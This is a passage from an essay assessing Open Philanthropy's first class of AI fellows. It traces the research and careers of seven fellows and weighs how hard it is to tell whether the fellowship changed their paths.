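A grant from the previous year gives a good idea of what Open Philanthropy then counted as safety research. *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) lists four topics from which Liang, Raghunathan's adviser, planned to choose: defending machine learning systems against deliberate attacks, verifying that the systems work as intended, getting them to recognise their own uncertainty, and giving them goals in ordinary language. The list overlaps with the two priorities Dewey named that year, reward learning and reliability.

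Raghunathan's research matched the first topic directly. She wanted to make machine learning systems "provably reliable and fair", especially when someone is trying to fool them. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers can test a classifier against every attack they know, but someone may invent a new one.

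A proof would show that, for a given picture, no alteration can change the classifier's answer as long as each pixel changes by less than a set amount. There are too many possible alterations to check each one, so researchers usually calculate an upper limit on how much any of them could shift the classifier's output. If that limit is too small to change the answer, the picture is safe from all attacks of that size. But the limit may be too high, in which case the method fails to certify pictures that are in fact safe.

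In describing a $100,000 gift for related work at Stanford, Open Philanthropy called research on models' worst-case performance a promising way to ensure that the models are "doing the right thing". Dewey had described a similar reliability problem in his talk.

Raghunathan was also already working in Liang's lab, which Open Philanthropy supported with a grant of $1,337,600 from July 2017 to July 2021. The grant was enough to support about three graduate students while Liang spent a fifth of his research time on the agenda. Dewey investigated both this grant and the fellowship, and Open Philanthropy hoped both would bring younger researchers into the field. It later recommended another $1.5 million for Liang's research, again mentioning building a "pipeline for younger researchers".

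No public document shows whether Raghunathan was one of the three students. If she was, her fellowship probably freed money for someone else in the lab. Either way, her adviser already had funding for safety research almost a year before she became a fellow.

Raghunathan finished her PhD in 2021, did postdoctoral research at Berkeley and became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. Schmidt Sciences, another funder, gave her an early-career award in 2022, and its profile, *Aditi Raghunathan*, describes her work as building robust systems "with guarantees". More recently, she has been looking for the root causes of failures in frontier models (the most advanced systems of the day) and for ways to make them safer, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, a guest profile from the machine learning podcast TWIML. The speaker profile *Aditi Raghunathan*, from the leading machine learning conference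 ICLR, lists Open Philanthropy among her research group's funders. She has the clearest career in safety of the seven, but she was also the best placed to have one without the fellowship.

Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn safely in the real world. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, and an error may make a robot crash. He had been working on the problem for several years. His entry in dblp, a database of computer science papers, includes a 2016 paper on safely tuning the controllers of quadrotors (four-propeller drones).

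*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026), which Berkenkamp co-wrote, describes a common approach to this kind of problem. Researchers use a statistical model to predict how well each untried setting will work and whether it will break a safety limit. They also calculate how uncertain each prediction is and let the machine try only settings that are very likely to be safe. A drone might begin with small changes to a cautious setting that already works. Each flight provides more data, which can reduce uncertainty about nearby settings and allow the drone to try a wider range.

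This was safety research in 2018, and it fits Dewey's heading of reliability. But it works best when a machine can measure what it must avoid, such as coming too close to a wall. Open Philanthropy was more worried about capable systems pursuing badly specified goals, where there may be no such measurement.

Berkenkamp became a research scientist at Bosch, where he was still working in 2024. According to his Bosch profile, he is interested in using information about uncertainty to make learning more efficient and safer. His subject has changed little since 2018, and the profile doesn't mention the long-term effects of AI.

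Ruth Fong was trying to understand what happens inside neural networks. A network can identify a dog in a photograph without producing an explanation that a person could check. One way to investigate what it relies on is to blur parts of the picture and see which changes lower its confidence. If blurring the grass lowers it more than blurring the dog, the network is probably relying more on the grass.

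Fong told the University of Oxford that such work was needed to understand failures, "such as AI reflecting human biases". She also hoped to reduce the risks of AI by encouraging more diversity among its developers, because a more diverse group would be more likely to notice preventable harms. Her examples were harms that existing systems could cause. Interpretability was not one of Liang's four topics, but it had become more central to Open Philanthropy's interests by the time of the later programme page.

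Fong joined Princeton's teaching faculty in 2021. According to her Princeton University page, *Ruth Fong*, she is a lecturer who teaches introductory courses and studies how to explain AI models, design more interpretable ones, and find and correct their failures. The page also mentions her contribution to a report on how AI developers could make verifiable claims about their systems. Long-term risk is not a stated focus, but both lines of work are useful to people concerned about it.

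### Language, problem-solving and games

Jon Gauthier's work was partly connected to safety. He was building computer models of how people acquire and understand language, hoping to set better objectives for AI systems that use it. One of his 2018 papers, written with his two supervisors, was about how learners use grammar to work out what words mean. Someone who hears "she gorped him the ball" can guess that gorping is a way of giving or sending, because other verbs in that pattern have similar meanings. Liang's plan to give AI systems goals in ordinary language would depend on this kind of understanding, but Gauthier's biography did not mention the connection.

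When he became a fellow, Gauthier wrote on his website that he and Open Philanthropy would collaborate to support "more interpretable, robust systems for language understanding" and discussion of AI's short-term and long-term risks. Some of his later papers fit the first part of that plan. In 2020 he and his colleagues released SyntaxGym, a website and software for testing language models' grasp of grammar. In a 2023 paper, he and others found that language models were better at judging whether a sentence was grammatical when it followed acceptable sentences with a matching structure, and worse when it followed unacceptable ones.

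Since September 2023, Gauthier has been a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, San Francisco. He uses computer models to explain how people understand and produce speech, and what their brains do in the process. In recent papers, he also examines how AI speech models work internally. The long-term effects of AI do not appear among his research topics.

Michael Janner was finishing his bachelor's degree at MIT and planned to study compositional representations, which a system builds from reusable parts. For example, a robot that has to find objects in ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions could learn these 30 parts and how they fit together, instead of learning all 1,000 combinations separately. This was mainstream research on making machines better at solving problems, and his biography described no link to safety.

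At Berkeley, Janner worked with the robotics researcher Sergey Levine. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022), Janner, Du and colleagues applied diffusion models, best known for generating images, to planning. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears, or in this case a plan of action. They tested the method on tasks that required looking far ahead or adapting to new demands. As of March 2026, Janner was a researcher at OpenAI, working on large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. His home page doesn't mention safety or long-term risk.

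Chris Maddison worked on more general tools: methods of inference and optimisation for large statistical models. Inference means using data to work out what is probably true of things that can't be observed. Exact answers often take too long to compute, so researchers estimate them by drawing random samples and averaging the results. In the basic version, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples, so a better method can save a lot of computing time. These tools are as useful to everyone else in the field as they are to safety researchers.

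Maddison, who had helped to found the AlphaGo team, worked at DeepMind two days a week during his doctorate, according to his blog. He became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto in 2020. In late 2026, he said he was interested in how the structure of real-world data gives rise to AI systems' abilities, and in building systems for medicine and biology that need less data. Risk is not a theme of his research page, but two of the six former doctoral students he lists now work at Transluce, a nonprofit lab that develops ways to understand and oversee AI systems. A search limited to the fellows' own research would miss this kind of influence, though nothing connects it to the fellowship.

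Noam Brown had created his winning poker program, Libratus, with his adviser. Poker is hard for computers in a different way from chess, because the players can't see each other's cards. A player who bets only with good hands soon reveals their strength, so a strong strategy has to include some bluffing and be hard to predict.

In his lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalled that in 2015 his university challenged four top professionals to play 80,000 poker hands against an earlier program, Claudico, with $120,000 in prize money. Claudico lost by an average of 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Libratus later won its match against professionals. Brown's biography described this work as strategic reasoning among several parties with incomplete information. That could be relevant to how advanced AI systems might bargain or compete, but the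 biography did not mention safety.

Brown later worked at Meta on CICERO, the first AI to reach human-level performance at the board game Diplomacy. He then moved to OpenAI, where, according to his home page in 2025, he studies "multi-step reasoning, self-play, and multi-agent AI". *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), a Latent Space interview, introduces him as one of the people credited with o1, an OpenAI model designed to spend more computing time on a problem before answering. This work may well affect the long-term course of AI more than any other fellow's, by advancing what AI can do. His home page does not mention any research on the consequences of those advances.

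### Did the fellowship change their careers?

The seven fellows mostly continued in the directions they had already chosen. Raghunathan, Berkenkamp and Fong were working on reliability, safe learning or interpretability in 2018 and still were years later. None of the other four has made AI safety a visible focus. If the fellowship mainly worked by persuading capable students to take up a new problem, one might expect at least one of the seven to have clearly changed direction.

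But short professional profiles are poor evidence of what people think. A fellow could also have chosen different projects without changing field, and the gatherings may have influenced colleagues or students who never held the fellowship.

It would be just as difficult to credit the fellowship if all seven now worked on safety. Open Philanthropy selected them for their interest in AI's long-term effects, so some would probably have pursued that interest anyway. The closest practical way to estimate what the fellows would have done without the fellowship is to follow applicants who only just missed out, since those applicants would have had similar abilities and interests. Open Philanthropy has not published any such comparison.

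Seven fellows would be too few for a firm answer, even with the data. For example, if three of the seven fellows and one of seven runners-up went on to work on safety, distributing those four careers at random among the 14 people would still give the fellows at least three of them 28 per cent of the time. A study of all 40 fellows from the five classes would be more likely to detect a real effect.

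A search found no later evaluation of the class by Open Philanthropy, although it may have done one privately. Open Philanthropy did say how it would judge the grant to Liang. It planned to discuss results about every six months and to base renewal partly on its advisers' view of the research and partly on how well the work had brought students into the field.

Newer fellowships have the same problem with much larger numbers. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine other AI safety and governance fellowships. About 80 per cent still worked in AI safety. Clay called this result "directional" because he had produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work. The sample also included only people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, who may be more likely than others to have stayed in the field.

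The 80 per cent figure is not a fair benchmark for Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows. Clay chose fellowships he thought could lead straight to a job in the field, whereas Open Philanthropy had looked for strong machine learning students, whatever their research topic. He also did not say how many participants would have entered AI safety without a fellowship, and asked for help finding out. One grantmaker replied that fellowship programmes were "a bit puzzling" to evaluate.

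Another reader asked how many participants had gone to the companies building the most advanced AI, and how many of those were working to make it more capable. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at such companies outside their safety teams. Two of Open Philanthropy's first seven fellows, Brown and Janner, are at OpenAI, and neither describes his job as safety work. Whether that counts against the fellowship depends partly on what they do there and who would otherwise have had those jobs.
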